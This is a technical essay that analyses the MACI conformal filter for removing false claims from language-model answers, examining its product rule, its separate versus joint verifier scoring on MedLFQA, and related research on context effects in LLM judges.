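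The product rule rarely keeps twenty claims at 0.95, though, because it stops while the product is still high. This makes it safer than the second row suggests. Each claim's chance of being false, $1 - p_i$, is at most $-\ln p_i$, and the sum of these logarithms for the kept claims is at most $-\ln \tau$. So if the scores are the true probabilities given the whole answer, and leaving the random step aside,

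$$\Pr(\text{all kept claims true}) \ge 1 + \ln \tau$$

whatever the dependence. For a threshold of 0.90 the right-hand side is 0.895, and for 0.80 it is 0.777. At thresholds this high, wrongly assuming independence can make the filter only slightly too lax. It can make the filter far too strict: with twenty claims at 0.95 that are always true or false together, a threshold of 0.90 keeps two claims when all twenty would have been safe.

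That second kind of error is the more likely one in practice. The exact joint probability is a product too, but of different factors:

$$\Pr(Y_1 = 1)\,\Pr(Y_2 = 1 \mid Y_1 = 1)\,\Pr(Y_3 = 1 \mid Y_1 = Y_2 = 1)\cdots$$

Under positive dependence, finding that some claims are true makes the next one more credible, so the later factors are higher than the separate scores and the plain product is too low. Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims tend to follow one another, which suggests positive dependence, although that comparison did not hold the wording fixed. Negative dependence also occurs, as when an answer gives two incompatible birth dates.

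Weak dependence between pairs can add up to a large error over a whole answer. In the earlier example of two unrelated facts from a model of uncertain accuracy, the product was about 0.02 too low. For ten such facts, the true joint probability is 0.31, but the product is only 0.11.

Calibration can correct some of this, because it sets the threshold from labels and doesn't need the product to be a correct probability. Suppose every answer has twenty claims, each scored 0.95, that are all true or all false together. The lowest safe threshold is 0 for the 95% of answers that are true, so for a target of 80%, calibration with enough labelled answers sets the threshold to 0. The filter then keeps every claim and still has 95% coverage. An uncalibrated threshold of 0.80 on the product would keep only four or five claims per answer.

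The repair works less well when dependence varies between answers. Suppose half of the answers are like those, while in the other half the twenty claims are independent. The scores are identical, so the filter has to treat both halves alike. It can keep eight claims per answer and reach an average coverage of just over 80%, with 95% in the dependent half and 66% in the independent half. A filter that could distinguish the halves would keep all twenty claims in each dependent answer and four in each independent one, an average of twelve, with at least 80% coverage in both halves.

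Separate thresholds for groups would solve this problem if the groups differed in how dependent their claims are. MACI's main grouping uses an index of the risk of false claims. The index rises with the length of the answer and with its use of lists, numbers and words such as "always". Longer answers might well have a different pattern of dependence, but the index was not designed to capture it.

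### A different rule in the appendix

An appendix to the MACI paper describes how the implementation computes the products, and the formula there doesn't match the one in the theory. It sorts the claims from the lowest score to the highest and multiplies their complements:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \big(1 - \hat{p}(P, c_{\pi(j)}) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the verifier's score, $\pi$ is the rising order and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The program adds up the negative logarithms of these factors and stops when the sum would exceed a budget. Noh and colleagues present this as a numerically stable form of the same filter. Taking logarithms is indeed harmless, since it preserves the order of the products. But replacing each score with its complement and starting from the other end changes the rule.

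With the poster's scores, the product of complements is 0.9 for the worst claim, 0.54 for the worst two and 0.027 for the worst three. If the claims are independent, 0.54 is the chance that both low-scoring claims are false. It doesn't measure whether the remaining three are true. The claims that fit within the budget must be the ones the filter removes, because otherwise it would keep the least credible claims and discard the best.

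Under this reading, the appendix rule still deletes the lowest-ranked claims first, as the product rule does, so for any single answer some budget gives the same result. But one budget may not match the product rule on every answer. Suppose one answer has two claims and another has twenty, all scored 0.9. The product rule with a threshold of 0.80 keeps two claims in each. To match it, the appendix rule would have to remove no claims from the first answer and eighteen from the second, but no budget can do this because the rule removes the same number from both.

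The theory therefore analyses a different rule from the complement rule. Theorems 1 and 2 still apply to the complement rule, because a larger budget can only remove more claims, but Lemma 2 and the argument about keeping as much as possible do not. The README of MLAI-Yonsei's *MACI*, the paper's code repository, describes the method as a product of claim-level scores but gives no formula, so it doesn't show which rule produced the reported results.

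Another appendix adds a version that uses a plain sum of the logarithms of the scores. Noh and colleagues describe it as combining the scores of several verifiers, but the sum runs up to $N_i$, the number of claims. They compared it on MedLFQA with two kinds of average that an independence assumption does not justify. All three stayed close to the coverage target. The table gives retention by risk group at a target of 80%.

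| Way of combining scores | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| Logarithm of the ordinary average | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Power mean, which gives high scores more weight | 67% | 66% | 54% |

At targets of 90% and 95%, retention with the ordinary average also stayed within five percentage points of retention with the product. Most of MACI's retention on these questions therefore does not seem to depend on multiplying scores, whichever formula the program used.

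A comparison with the older filters is less informative about the product. When all methods used the same scores, based on how often a claim recurs in sampled answers, MACI kept 70%, 71% and 58% of claims in the three risk groups at the 80% target. The filter of Cherian and colleagues kept 68%, 66% and 43%, and the single-threshold filter kept 6% or 7%. Noh and colleagues credit the structure of their method, but MACI also had a separate threshold for each of these groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product.

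## The experiment that compared separate and joint scoring

In an appendix to the MACI paper, Noh and colleagues compare their filter, MACI, which scores claims separately, with a variant called MACI-Joint that scores them together. They describe no other change, so both versions presumably multiply the scores and calibrate the threshold in the same way.

Noh and colleagues wanted to know whether the verifiers do better when they can use the relationships between claims. A verifier given the whole list could, for example, detect that two claims contradict each other and lower both scores.

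### Questions, reference answers and labels

The comparison uses the MedLFQA sample described earlier, with 1,500 of its 2,000 answers for calibration and 500 for testing.

*OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) assembled MedLFQA from four older collections of health questions. Medical experts had already answered the questions in two of these collections and some of those in a third. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the remaining 3,981 of the 4,948 questions (about 80%).

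To justify this, Jeong and colleagues had three doctors compare GPT-4's answers with expert answers to the same questions. The doctors rated GPT-4's answers better on reasoning and on including important information. But the comparison covered only questions that already had an expert answer, so it is indirect evidence about the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MedLFQA.

GPT-3.5-Turbo made the labels from these reference answers, so most labels record whether it found support for a claim in a text written by another language model. The reference answers average about 55 to 119 words (the unit is presumably words) in the different parts of MedLFQA, while the answers under test contain about 17 claims each. Reference answers this short can easily omit a correct claim. In the arthritis example, GPT-3.5-Turbo marked joint stiffness false, although it is a common symptom of reactive arthritis.

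Labels like that one make retention harder to interpret. If a true claim is labelled false, calibration counts a well-informed verifier's high score for it as a mistake. If this happens often, the threshold rises and the filter removes more claims from every answer. So retention could fall if joint scoring made the verifiers more accurate about mislabelled claims.

### What the verifiers received

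MACI averages the scores of its three verifiers, using weights it fits for each group of questions. For any set of weights, it finds the cut-off that keeps nearly all the true claims, then picks the weights that let the fewest false claims past that cut-off. Noh and colleagues don't say whether they fitted new weights for the joint scores. If they did, the new weights could have hidden some of the harm from joint scoring by giving more weight to whichever verifier did best on the full list. Averaging can also hide changes, since one verifier's score for a claim may rise while another's falls.

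The published prompt for separate scoring has places for the question and one claim. Its scoring guide reserves 1.0 for claims that are certain or have very strong evidence. Widely accepted claims get 0.8 to 0.9, and claims that conflict with the available evidence get 0.1 to 0.3. The guide has no description for a score of 0.7. A verifier that follows it closely will use a few typical values, so a small change in its assessment may not change the score.

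Noh and colleagues did not publish the prompt for joint scoring, but it may be the same as their published prompt with more claims added. The published prompt specifies a list of evaluations as output, each with a claim number, written reasoning and a score. This format is odd for one claim but would suit a whole answer.

If so, the order of the claims could matter. A language model writes its output in order, so when it scores the fifth claim, its reasoning and scores for the first four are part of the text it is continuing. An early mistake could affect later scores. Noh and colleagues don't report the order in which they listed the claims, or whether they tried more than one.

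The sample prompt on the paper's conference poster includes the full list of claims but asks about only one. If the main experiment used this wording, the verifiers saw the full list in both versions, and the comparison only tested whether they should score one claim or all of them per call. This is unlikely given the paper's description of the main experiment and its published prompt. The poster may show a simplified form of the ideal verifier's task. The README in MLAI-Yonsei's code repository gives a command for running MACI on MedLFQA but doesn't mention joint scoring, so it doesn't settle the question.

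### Risk groups and targets

The results cover three groups of answers, with low, medium and high risk of false claims. The risk index described earlier is based only on features of the text. Some features raise it, and others, such as the phrases "according to" and "research shows", lower it. Noh and colleagues don't report how they weighted these features, what cutoffs they used between the groups or how many answers each group contains.

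The index separates better answers from worse ones. In another test, a filter that kept about 98% of claims left 64% of low-risk answers free of false claims, compared with 56% of medium-risk and 41% of high-risk answers. To reach 80% coverage, a filter therefore has much more to correct in the high-risk group.

With coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, there are nine pairs of results for each way of scoring.

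### Results

Changes in the table are in percentage points, and a plus sign means that the figure was higher with joint scoring.

| Risk group | Target | Coverage, separate | Coverage, joint | Change | Retention, separate | Retention, joint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 79% | 80% | +1 | 78% | 75% | −3 |
| Low | 90% | 89% | 91% | +2 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Low | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 37% | 36% | −1 |
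| Medium | 80% | 79% | 80% | +1 | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Medium | 90% | 91% | 90% | −1 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Medium | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 31% | 34% | +3 |
| High | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 64% | 60% | −4 |
| High | 90% | 89% | 90% | +1 | 41% | 38% | −3 |
| High | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 26% | 25% | −1 |

Coverage differs by at most two points, as expected after calibration, so retention is the more informative comparison. Joint scoring changes retention by −4 to +4 points, with an average change of −0.4. In an answer with 17 claims, four points is about two-thirds of a claim.

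Retention with joint scoring is higher in the medium-risk group and lower in the high-risk group at all three targets. Within each group, the three targets use the same answers, labels and scores and differ only in the threshold, so they aren't separate tests of this pattern. If the joint scores happened to suit the medium-risk answers in this sample, retention would probably be higher at every target.

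The three groups contain different answers, and their results were mixed. High-risk answers tend to be longer, so if verifiers became less accurate with long lists, that could explain the loss in that group. It would not explain why retention rose in the medium-risk group and fell slightly in the low-risk group. Noh and colleagues don't report the accuracy of joint scores by answer length.

### How large the differences really are

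Even small differences in coverage matter when comparing retention, because the filter has to remove a lot of text to raise coverage a little. With separate scoring in the low-risk group, moving from the 80% to the 90% target raises coverage by 10 points and lowers retention by 26, or about 2.6 points of retention for each point of coverage. At the 80% target in that group, joint scoring has three points less retention than separate scoring but one point more coverage, which could account for most of the difference in retention. At the 90% target, joint scoring has the same retention and two points more coverage, so it arguably did better.

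Retention falls by a similar amount per point of coverage between most of the other targets. If each additional point of coverage lowers retention by 2.5 points throughout the table, adjusting for coverage moves the average change in retention from −0.4 to about +0.7, and the medium-risk group no longer gains at the 90% target. This adjustment is rough, partly because the published figures are rounded to whole percentage points. But it shows that neither the average nor the pattern across groups is reliable enough to determine which way of scoring is better.

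Chance could also produce differences of this size. Noh and colleagues report no standard deviations or confidence intervals for the comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. If the three groups are equally large, each has about 500 calibration answers. At the 80% target, the coverage that a threshold achieves in the long run then varies between random calibration sets with a standard deviation of

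$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. At 2.5 points of retention per point of coverage, this corresponds to about 4.5 points of retention, slightly more than the largest difference in the table.

Averaging over repeated trials reduces this noise. The figures for separate scoring match those in the paper's main results, which are averages over 30 trials. With 30 independent trials, the standard deviation of the average would fall from 4.5 points to less than one. But all the trials draw on the same 2,000 answers, so repeating them can't show how much the results would change with other answers. Noh and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran with joint scoring, or whether both versions used the same splits. Using the same splits would remove much of the noise from the comparison, because an unusually easy or hard set of answers would affect both versions.

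In MACI's results, scores based on how often a claim recurs in sampled answers gave retention only 3.2 points lower on average than the verifiers' probabilities did, and at most eight points lower, across the same nine combinations of group and target. Joint scoring changed average retention even less. Since retention changed so little even with a very different kind of evidence, similar retention doesn't show that the separate and joint scores were themselves similar.

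Only a claim-by-claim comparison could show whether the filter keeps the same claims with separate and joint scores, and Noh and colleagues don't provide one. The filter might keep 12 of an answer's 17 claims with either set of scores, but not the same 12. They also don't report how much individual scores changed, how often a claim's score crossed the threshold, or whether joint scoring helped with claims that contradict or repeat one another. Such claims may be only a small share of the total, so a large improvement on them could have little effect on average retention.

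### Cost and the other datasets

Joint scoring needs far fewer calls, as calculated earlier, and doesn't repeat the question and instructions for every claim. But it isn't necessarily faster. Noh and colleagues report that scoring a biography with Llama-3.3-70B took 1.2 seconds. The biographies in their sample have about 27 claims each, so the separate calls probably ran in parallel. A joint call could take longer because the model has to write its reasoning about all the claims one after another. Noh and colleagues compare MACI's running time with that of other methods, but they give no times or costs for MACI-Joint.

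They also tested MACI on two other datasets but report joint scoring only for MedLFQA. One is the sample of biographies, with 2,000 answers and 53,804 claims. A verifier might gain more from seeing the full list of claims there, because all the claims in a biography are supposed to describe one person, so the others can reveal a mix-up like the one between the two Dick Hanleys. There is also more room for improvement, since MACI keeps only 43% of the claims in the biographies at the 80% target, compared with 71% on MedLFQA.

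The other dataset, ExpertQA, has 2,000 answers to questions that specialists wrote from professional experience. The same specialists judged the claims in the answers, so its labels are more trustworthy than MedLFQA's, which came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Running the comparison on ExpertQA would have avoided the main weakness of MedLFQA's labels, but ExpertQA's answers have only about six claims each, which gives the verifier less context.

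### What Noh and colleagues conclude

Noh and colleagues describe the two versions as having similar coverage and retention. They think this suggests that a verifier can treat each claim as a "comparatively independent decision unit" even when it has the full list. They consider separate scoring a practical choice, and the independence assumption an approximation that simplifies the theory with little loss of performance.

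The practical conclusion is reasonable for these medical questions and these three models. Separate scoring kept about as much text as joint scoring at about the same coverage, and nothing in the results suggests that MACI would have done much better with joint scoring. The suggestion about how verifiers treat claims has less support, because Noh and colleagues report only totals for groups of answers. The results also don't necessarily support the independence assumption, since both versions appear to multiply the scores as if the claims were independent.

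## Why similar coverage does not test independence

Noh and colleagues word their conclusion cautiously, but their argument is simple. If the claims in an answer depended on one another, a verifier with the full list could use that dependence to score them better. Better scores would change coverage or retention. Neither changed much, so the claims must be close to independent.

Coverage differed by at most two points between separate and joint scoring, and retention by at most four, but these small differences don't show that the claims are independent. Calibration holds coverage near its target whatever the scores are, and retention responds to only some changes in the scores. Claims can also be completely dependent without giving the verifier anything it could use.

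### Coverage reaches its target with any scores

The proof uses only each answer's lowest safe threshold, written $E_1, \dots, E_n$ for the labelled answers and $E_{n+1}$ for a new one. As before, the filter's threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $E_1, \dots, E_n$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The claims the filter keeps in the new answer are all true exactly when $E_{n+1}$ is no higher than that threshold.

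If the answers are exchangeable, so are these numbers. Leaving ties aside, $E_{n+1}$ is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking of all the numbers. It is at or below the $k$-th smallest labelled value exactly when it takes one of the lowest $k$ places, so

$$\Pr(\text{all kept claims true}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Because $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, this probability is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the probability. With 500 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the probability is 451/501, or 90.02%.

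This proof does not depend on the quality of the scores. It requires only that the filter compute every answer's number by the same procedure, without fitting that procedure to the calibration answers. Joint scoring meets this condition, as separate scoring does, because each joint call uses the claims of only one answer. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) shows that the guarantee also holds when the scores contain random noise, if the noise is drawn independently and in the same way for every example.

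A verifier that picked its scores at random would therefore also reach the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) makes this point about conformal methods in general, and Mohri and Hashimoto included random scores as a baseline for their claim filter. Suppose every answer has 17 claims, one of them false, and the verifier draws each score uniformly from 0 to 1. With a single-threshold filter, the lowest safe threshold is essentially the false claim's score, which is below 0.90 in 90% of answers. A 90% target therefore gives a threshold of about 0.90. The filter reaches 90% coverage but keeps only a random tenth of the claims, whereas a perfect verifier would let it keep 16 of the 17.

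In the main results of Noh and colleagues, filters with the same coverage also differed in usefulness. On MedLFQA with a 90% target, the single-threshold filter, the filter of Cherian and colleagues and MACI all had 90% coverage, but they kept 2%, 31% and 50% of the claims, respectively.

The 2% may be worse than chance. Another filter in the same paper kept 97% of the MedLFQA claims, and 56% of its answers had no false claims, so perhaps half of the original answers had none. If each of the other answers had three false claims, a single-threshold filter with random scores would keep about 7% of all claims at 90% coverage. Three is a guess, but random scores would keep as little as 2% only if each faulty answer had about eleven false claims. Ties are one possible cause. The single-threshold filter scored each claim by how often it recurred in a few sampled answers, so many true and false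 claims may share the top score, and a threshold above that score removes them all.

Coverage is still worth reporting, because a result clearly below the target points to a fault in the calibration or a change in the data. On ExpertQA, the single-threshold filter had 91% coverage at all three targets, so it fell short of the 95% target. If the answers are exchangeable and the filter follows the procedure, the proof rules out such a shortfall except by chance. Retention was also 13% at all three targets, so the threshold had probably reached its upper limit. To produce a shortfall, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and tested it on answers from another model. Coverage could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Neither failure is related to dependence between claims.

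In addition, the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may be wrong. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that for any kind of labelling error, there is some score for which calibrating on the faulty labels lowers the true coverage. Separate and joint scoring could therefore have the same recorded coverage but different true coverage. Suppose the labelling model marked a false claim as correct, and the rest of the answer reveals the error. A verifier given the full list of claims might score that claim low enough for the filter to remove it. The reader would then see one fewer error, but recorded coverage would stay the same.

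### What retention responds to

Since calibration fixes coverage, any evidence from the comparison has to come from retention, which depends on the scores. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in practice. For example, on Cherian and colleagues' medical questions, a learned combination of four scores kept an average of 39% of the claims at a 90% target, while a single score based on sampled answers kept 24%.

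To keep many claims, a filter needs scores that rank true claims above false ones within each answer and are comparable across answers. Suppose one answer has a true claim at 0.90 and a false one at 0.80, while another has a true claim at 0.70 and a false one at 0.60. Both answers rank their claims correctly, but a single threshold that removes the false claim from the first answer also removes both claims from the second.

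Joint scoring could affect these two qualities in opposite ways. A verifier that sees the full list can compare the claims in an answer directly, which may improve their ranking. But it may also score each claim relative to the others in the answer, which would make a score of 0.80 mean different things in different answers. Retention could then stay the same even though both qualities had changed.

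Some large changes in the scores have no effect on retention. With a single threshold, only the order of the scores matters. With the product rule, squaring every score squares every running product. Calibration then squares the threshold too, so the filter keeps the same claims, except for differences caused by the random step. If joint scoring had turned every 0.90 into 0.81 and every 0.50 into 0.25, the verifiers' confidence would have been much lower, but retention would have barely changed.

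Coverage and retention also don't measure how many errors reach the reader. Suppose 100 answers contain 17 claims each, and a filter keeps 1,190 of the 1,700 claims. If 20 of the filtered answers contain an error, coverage is 80% and retention is 70%, whether each of those 20 answers contains one false claim or three. The difference matters when claims are dependent, because false claims with a common cause tend to appear together. If joint scoring caught two of three invented details about the same clinical trial, the answer would still count as a failure because of the third.

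At strict targets, very different verifiers can give similar results. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models as verifiers, with reference texts to check against. They measured how often a filtered answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. At a 95% target, the model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion on all three of their datasets. This result does not show that the two models judge claims in the same way.

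### Full dependence without any difference

Suppose an answer makes two claims about a clinical trial, and nothing in the text indicates whether the trial is real. In 90% of such answers, the trial is real and both claims are true. In the other 10%, the model invented the trial and both claims are false.

The right score for each claim is 0.90, whether the verifier receives it alone or with the other, because the wording of one claim gives no information about whether the other is true. A perfect verifier therefore returns the same scores in separate and joint scoring, and the filter keeps the same claims. Coverage and retention are identical, even though each claim's label completely determines the other's.

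The table compares this case with one in which each claim is true 90% of the time, independently of the other. The last row assumes the product rule and enough labelled answers to calibrate precisely.

| | Both true or both false | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each claim, separate scoring | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score of each claim, joint scoring | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that both are true | 0.90 | 0.81 |
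| Retention at an 85% target, either way of scoring | 100% | 78% |

Dependence makes a large difference to how much text the filter can keep. When the two claims in an answer are always both true or both false, 90% of the answers are free of errors before filtering, so the filter can keep every answer unchanged. When the claims are independent, only 81% are error-free, and the filter has to drop one of the two claims in nearly half of the answers. But switching from separate to joint scoring changes nothing in either case.

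A result supports independence only if it is more likely when claims are independent than when they are not. In this example, a perfect verifier produces the same null result in both cases, so the result does not favor either explanation.

### A difference without any dependence

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a verifier scores each claim separately. Half of the answers contain two true claims, which score 0.95 and 0.90. The other half contain a true claim that scores 0.70 and a false one that scores 0.40. The claims in each answer concern unrelated facts, so the wording and label of one give no information about the other.

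At an 80% target, a single-threshold filter needs a threshold just above 0.40. It removes the false claims and keeps all the true ones, so retention is 75%.

Now suppose that in a joint call the verifier scores the claims in each answer relative to each other, giving 0.95 to the stronger claim and 0.50 to the weaker one. The threshold has to rise above 0.50, which also removes one true claim from each error-free answer, and retention falls to 50%. This drop comes only from how the verifier used the scale, since the labels are independent and the right score for every claim is the same as before. Anyone who treats similar results as a sign of independence would wrongly treat this drop as a sign of dependence.

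### Other explanations for the null result

In the clinical trial example, the other claim contained no useful information. In real answers it often might, but retention could still be the same for several reasons.

Verifiers that saw the claims together may have made little use of the other claims when judging each one. The published prompt includes instructions to understand the claim in the context of the original question and to check it against established facts and "basic logical consistency", but not to compare it with other claims. If the joint prompt had similar instructions, a model could have judged the claims one at a time. This fits Noh and colleagues' suggestion that a verifier can treat each claim as a separate decision. But judging claims separately doesn't show that they are independent, just as a teacher can grade two exams separately when one student has copied from the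 other.

Another possibility is that the verifiers didn't need the context. Many of the questions concern common conditions and drugs, and the three verifiers are newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the answers. A model that has learned the symptoms of reactive arthritis gains nothing from a claim about swelling when it judges one about stiffness. If so, the full list might help much more with claims about an obscure person or trial. This can't be the whole explanation, because MACI kept only half of the claims at the 90% target. The scores were therefore far from perfect, even if some of the apparent mistakes were faults in the labels.

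Gains and losses from joint scoring may have cancelled out. Joint scoring might increase retention by helping the model with claims that contradict each other, and reduce it when a long list distracts the model. The mix of gains and losses across the risk groups fits this explanation, but it could also be due to chance.

The labels may have hidden a real gain, because they penalize a verifier for correctly trusting a claim that is missing from the reference answer. The labels may also depend on each other more than the facts do. The labelling model's earlier verdicts stayed in its prompt, so after a series of "true" verdicts it may have been more likely to give another. A verifier couldn't use this dependence even in a joint call, because it received the text of the other claims but not their verdicts.

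We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the totals Noh and colleagues published, but scores for individual claims could help. If the verifiers ignored the context, the scores should hardly differ between separate and joint scoring. If gains and losses cancelled out, many scores should have moved, some towards the label and some away from it. If the verifiers already had the knowledge they needed, the scores should change little for familiar topics and more for obscure ones.

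### How similar is similar enough

The size of the test set limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. If the 500 test answers split evenly into three risk groups, each group has about 167. At 90% coverage, the standard error for one split into calibration and test answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{167}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. A measured coverage of 90% is then compatible with long-run values from roughly 85% to 95%. Repeated splits reduce this uncertainty only in part, since they share the same answers.

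When estimates are imprecise, failing to find a clear difference is weak evidence that the true difference is small. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to interpreting such results, points out that no statistical procedure can show that the difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the entire population. They can use equivalence testing to test whether the difference is too small to matter.

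An ordinary test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that two methods do not differ, while an equivalence test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that they differ by enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, such as five points of retention. They then run two one-sided tests, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains step by step. One tests whether the data rule out a gain larger than five points, and the other a loss larger than five points. If both succeed, the researchers can call the methods equivalent within that margin. In practice, they can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

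Statistics can't supply the margin. *baymedr*, an article about software for such tests in medicine, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines. For back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, for example, researchers have used 9 millimetres, the point at which patients report feeling slightly better instead of the same. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily pick one that gives the answer they want. Someone who already knows that the largest change in retention was four points can call the methods similar by choosing a margin of five, or different by choosing three.

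Noh and colleagues did not set a margin, but an example with an invented spread can illustrate the result a test might give. Suppose that the change in retention from separate to joint scoring has a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, and that the published averages came from one split.

| Answers at the 80% target | Change in retention | 90% confidence interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
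| High-risk group (167) | −4.0 | −6.5 to −1.5 | no |
| All three groups (500) | −1.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 | yes |

Under these assumptions, the two ways of scoring would be equivalent overall, but joint scoring would do worse on high-risk answers. The larger the spread, the wider both intervals would be.

Tighter margins need many more answers, as the primer *Equivalence Tests* explains. With the same spread and no true difference, having an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 140 answers for a margin of five points, 860 for two points and 3,400 for one point. The test set had 500 answers, which is enough for the five-point margin but not for the other two.

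A developer choosing between separate and joint scoring could set a sensible margin for an equivalence test. For example, they might accept losing one claim in a 17-claim answer, or about six points of retention, to make one call per verifier instead of 17. But no margin would let the test settle whether the claims are independent, because completely dependent labels produced a difference of exactly zero in the clinical trial example. Testing coverage for equivalence would show even less, since random scores would also pass with enough answers.

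Despite these objections, a developer using this filter on similar medical questions can choose between separate and joint scoring mainly by cost and convenience. If joint scoring had consistently raised retention by ten points, the gain would probably have been visible despite the noise. But the developer would still need other evidence before treating the product of the scores as the probability that all the kept claims are true.

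## Whether a verdict changes when the verifier sees other items

Coverage and retention can't show whether joint scoring changed the scores of individual claims. Researchers who use language models to grade answers have studied a closely related question. They have a model judge an answer against a checklist, once with a separate call for each item and once with the whole checklist in a single call. They then compare the two verdicts on every item.

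A context effect is a change in a verdict or score caused by showing the verifier the other items. It can come from relevant information, as when the year of birth in Dick Hanley's biography exposes the mistake about his death. Interference is a context effect that does not come from relevant information, such as a verdict changing when the list is reordered. Comparing separate and joint verdicts does not distinguish useful context from interference, so experimenters also have to vary the list in ways that add no information.

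### Checklists judged item by item and all at once

The most detailed experiments of this kind are in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. One dataset was HealthBench, which pairs each medical conversation with a checklist of yes-or-no items about the chatbot's last reply. They used at most ten items per conversation. They prompted the models to give a short analysis and a verdict on each item, much as the model in MACI is prompted to reason before each score.

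They changed the list in four ways while keeping the conversation and the tested item the same. Expansion goes from a single item to the full list, and subsetting goes from a short list to a longer one that contains it. Reordering shuffles the items. Noise injection adds items from the checklists of unrelated conversations. The paper has no separate results for subsetting.

With expansion on HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of items the same verdict whether it judged them alone or in the full list, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because one changed verdict is enough to stop a conversation from matching. If each of ten verdicts had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, all ten would stay the same about 30% of the time.

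Random variation between runs seems too small to explain this. When the researchers repeated evaluations with different random seeds, every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. At that rate, all ten verdicts would match in about 82% of lists. But the 98% figure is for items judged alone, and the paper doesn't report one for repeated joint calls. The test set was also small, with only 50 of the 500 HealthBench conversations, so the 36% is about 18 conversations.

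### Order and unrelated items

Reordering a checklist or adding items written for other conversations (noise injection) gives the verifier no information about whether a reply meets an item, so these tests help to separate interference from useful context. The table gives the share of HealthBench verdicts that changed in each test. In the noise test, unrelated items made up 40% of the list.

| Model | Alone or in the full list | Different order | Unrelated items added |
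|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.6% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.3% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7% | 21.7% | 24.5% |

For the two larger Qwen3 models, shuffling the list changed almost as many verdicts as switching from separate to joint judging, so interference alone could account for most of the difference between the two modes. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't isolate the effect of useful context, because a comparison of two shuffled lists includes the effects of two orders, while a comparison with separate judging includes the effect of only one.

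Some of these verdict changes may reflect ordinary sensitivity to the prompt rather than the presence of other items. Language models sometimes change their answers after a trivial change in formatting, so almost any edit might flip a borderline verdict. Rewording the instructions in a single-item prompt would show how often verdicts change without other items, and so how much of the effect is specific to lists.

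The evidence that interference grows with the length of the list is mixed. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with checklist items graded on a five-level scale, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate scores by an average of 0.20 levels with two items, 0.34 with four and 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, the share of changed verdicts stayed nearly the same, at 10.5%, 11.8% and 11.6%. The share of HealthBench conversations in which every verdict matched fell from 80% to 35%, but a constant rate of changed verdicts per item would produce nearly the same fall. The eight-item results on ResearchQA also seem to come from only 37 answers, since all the published shares are multiples of 1/37. These results give little basis for predicting how much interference a list of 17 claims would cause.

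The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes when a model produces the next word. In ten ResearchQA evaluations, they measured how Qwen3-14B divided its attention among the items and the analyses already written as it analyzed each item. On average, 62% went to its analysis of that item. While the model wrote about the second item, 17% went to its analysis of the first. This fits the idea that early judgments influence later ones. But attention weights don't establish cause, and a model that made good use of related items would also have to attend to them.

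### Changed verdicts and similar accuracy

A large number of changed verdicts need not make a verifier more or less accurate overall. The researchers compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as a reference. For yes-or-no items, every changed verdict either gains or loses an agreement with the reference. If $f$ is the share of verdicts that changed, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates of agreement with GPT-4.1 alone and together, then

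$$\text{share that changed towards GPT-4.1} = \frac{f + (b - a)}{2},$$

provided that all three figures come from the same verdicts. The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Model | Agreement with GPT-4.1, alone | Agreement, together | Changed towards GPT-4.1 | Changed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 5% | 6% |
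| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 15% | 12% |

About one in nine of Qwen3-32B's verdicts changed, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by only 1.5 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance in a test set of this size. An average can therefore stay about the same while many individual verdicts change, as may have happened with retention in the MACI experiment.

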